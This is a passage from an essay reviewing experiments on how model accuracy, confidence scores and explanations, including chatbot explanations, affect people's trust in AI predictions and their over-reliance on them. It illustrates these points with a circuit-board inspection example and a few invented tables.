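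With only 20 results, an observed accuracy of 80% is weak evidence against a stated 90%, because a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. But the same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 samples of that size, so people had good reason to disregard the stated 90% after seeing 55%. For a data scientist, such a gap would suggest that the test data differ from the data in use, or that somebody made a mistake in the test.

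Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

None of these experiments included an explanation of how the model worked. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanations separately. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with the help of a classifier. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. With each prediction, some participants saw highlights on the four words that influenced it most, others saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw no explanation. The table shows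 how much participants said they trusted the system, on a five-point scale.

| Classifier accuracy | Faithful explanation | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered more than the explanation, and no explanation increased reported trust. Random highlighting reduced trust in the middling classifier, so people noticed that something was wrong. In the census survey by Kaur and colleagues, rearranged charts did not reduce people's confidence in the explanations, probably because a chart with the wrong input names looks more plausible than highlighting on a word like "the".

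Even the random words carried some information. The tweets averaged only 14 or 15 words, and the classifiers gave the same answer for four random words as for the whole tweet about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a guess. The experiment therefore compared very good explanations with poor ones, and may understate the harm of a completely false explanation.

With the 97% classifier, participants who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, but they were more likely to follow its mistakes. They gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% without an explanation. This classifier made at most about one mistake per participant, and each group had only about 32 people, so the 36% represents roughly a dozen decisions. The result is still an early sign that a faithful explanation can make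 a wrong answer more convincing.

These experiments show that people respond to accuracy figures, but they don't test whether data scientists can judge if a figure is sound. To test this, researchers would need to give people test sets with known flaws, such as duplicates of the training examples, and count how many notice.

### Prediction: guessing outputs and forecasting performance

Experiments on the prediction intent usually measure simulatability, a person's ability to guess a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two ways. In the first, people studied a model's predictions with explanations, then guessed its output on new inputs without explanations. In the second, they saw one input with its output and explanation, then guessed the model's output on an altered version of that input.

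Rong and colleagues count only LIME as a success among the methods tested, and only for data in tables. Hase and Bansal say that a method that shows similar examples also helped people in the second test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which is another reason not to rely on the favourable Siemens ratings.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some models used few inputs and others many, and some participants could see how the model calculated its prices. People who could see a simple model's calculation were better at guessing its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see how a model calculated its prices were also worse at noticing when it had made a large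 mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Simulatability is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a person can spot a model's errors, and an even worse one to how well the model will work in future. A model's future accuracy is the share of future cases in which its output, *f*(*x*), equals the right answer, *y*. Forecasting it requires knowing which inputs will arrive and what the right answers will be, but a person who can simulate the model perfectly knows only *f*(*x*).

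The earlier inspection model flags any board with dull solder or a narrow joint. Suppose the factory switches to a solder that looks dull even when the joint is sound. The model will now flag every board, so a person who knows the rule can predict every output. If 5% of the boards are defective, the model's accuracy will be 5%. To predict that accuracy in advance, the data scientist would have needed to know about the new solder and how many boards are defective.

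In the tweet experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues made the 3%-accurate classifier by reversing the labels in the training data of the 97%-accurate one, so it always gave the opposite answer and was just as predictable. Yet participants who saw no explanation rated its predictability at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the accurate classifier, so people may partly mean that a model is right when they call it predictable.

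A few experiments ask people to predict when a model will fail, which is closer to what a data scientist needs. Rong and colleagues list two with image models, and heat maps did not clearly help in either. The LIME experiment on choosing a classifier also partly tests prediction, because participants had to say which of the two would do better on data they had not seen. But they only had to rank the classifiers, and a factory also needs to know whether the better one will be good enough.

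More recent studies, such as the 2026 credit-card study by Xuan and colleagues, still test what people can infer about single outputs. Davis and colleagues propose a test that is more relevant to repairing models. Participants see a model's results on its own data and on two other data sets, then say whether adding one of these two sets to the training data would significantly improve the model's results on the other. The researchers can then retrain the model to check their answers. A Siemens repair, such as adding the viscosity of the solder paste as an input, could be tested in the same way.

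### Trust: relying on the right outputs

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. To measure either, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong.

Suppose an inspection model judges 100 boards and gets 80 right. An inspector accepts or reverses each verdict. The table shows three invented results.

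| | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | All verdicts accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Useful explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 80 verdicts to 96 but does not increase the number of correct decisions. Over-reliance rises from 50% to 90% of the wrong verdicts, which cancels out the benefit of accepting more of the right ones. The useful explanation leaves total acceptance at 80 but prevents 12 mistakes. The persuasive explanation would look better in a study that measured only how often people accepted the model's verdicts or how much they said they trusted it.

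Higher trust is sometimes an improvement. An inspector who reversed half of the model's correct verdicts would do better to trust it more. But researchers can't tell from the trust score alone whether higher trust is an improvement. Davis and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations help people with a task, and letting trust grow as people use a system that works. They would measure trust only in long studies of whole systems in real use. They argue that an explanation designed to maximise trust could hide what the system can do.

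Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) measured trust and accuracy separately in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants predicted people's incomes with the help of a model. When they saw the model's confidence in each prediction, they relied on it more where it was confident and less where it wasn't, as they should. Explanations of individual predictions had no such effect. The confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate, partly because people and the model found the same cases difficult, so participants who knew the model was probably wrong often had no better answer themselves.

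Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. The tasks were judging the sentiment of two kinds of review and answering questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Like the persuasive explanation in the table, they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

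Explanations don't always have this effect. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified trees from photographs of single leaves. Those who saw only the model's answers did about as well as the model, which suggests that they mostly copied it. Those who also saw explanations did better than the model. One likely reason is that an explanation can show people what to look for in a leaf, and they can then check the answer by eye. They can't check a prediction of somebody's income this way.

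### The 2025 experiment with conversational assistants

After 2021, language models made it possible to discuss explanations in ordinary language. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such conversations improve people's reliance on AI. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. The other three groups got the same explanations from a chatbot. The first chatbot offered fixed choices, the second also referred to the inputs the participant had called important, and the third used GPT-4, now an old model, and accepted any question.

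The researchers measured reliance in cases where a participant's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. There were only two possible decisions, so either the participant or the AI was right. The participant should have switched if the AI was right and kept their decision otherwise.

| Help with the recommendation | Agreed with the AI in the end | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own decision when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
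|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed choices | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that used participant's criteria | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct decision for a wrong recommendation. With the GPT-4 chatbot, people kept their correct decision only 11% of the time when the recommendation was wrong. This percentage is rough, because the AI made only three mistakes, and a participant who had already made the same mistake had no correct decision to give up. But the difference from the group without explanations was large and statistically significant for all four interfaces.

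Final accuracy differed little between groups, and the differences could be due to chance. Over-reliance increased, but decisions were no worse overall because people also accepted more of the AI's correct answers. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, higher than the average in any group, so under-reliance also lowered accuracy in this task. Measuring only over-reliance would not have shown this.

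The GPT-4 group was also the worst at identifying which inputs mattered. He and colleagues asked participants for the three most important inputs, and this group's answers matched SHAP's ranking least. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations, so rushing is unlikely to be the cause.

The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. This is plausible, since people who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it more. But the experiment did not test the illusion directly, for example by asking people to rate their understanding again after trying to use it. Fluent answers may also have persuaded people without making them feel they understood more deeply.

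A data scientist would over-rely on a recommendation by accepting a model that is worse than an available alternative. Measuring this would take more effort than measuring reliance on loan decisions, because a project produces one recommendation instead of ten. Researchers would need many data scientists and would have to make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose.

### Data scientists and lay people

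Few of these experiments used people who build models for a living. The table shows who took part in the main ones and whether some participants worked without an explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | 27 graduate students with machine-learning training | One model | No; same people before and after |
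| Ribeiro and colleagues, model choice | Crowd workers | Two models | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Crowd workers | One model's predictions | No explanations used |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Online volunteers and paid participants | One model's predictions | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model | One model | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 306 people, 22.5% with a machine-learning background | One model's predictions | Yes |
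| Abarca and colleagues | 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts | A model they had trained | No |

The experiments with lay people show that explanations can make wrong outputs more convincing, but not how often this happens to data scientists. Training might protect them. In the study by Abarca and colleagues, experts reported less trust than novices, but the trust questionnaire was not very consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.60, where 0.7 is a common minimum). The study also did not establish how much trust the models deserved, so the experts may have been appropriately cautious or too suspicious.

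Expertise can also make explanations less helpful. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists missed most of the planted faults despite their training, so over-reliance may not be limited to lay people.

Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning. The crowd workers in the LIME experiment could reject the worse classifier because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A data scientist at a circuit-board factory may not know whether a bright patch on a heat map is a normal reflection or an early sign of a crack, but an engineer on the production line could tell immediately. For some questions, someone other than the data scientist may be the best person to read the explanation.
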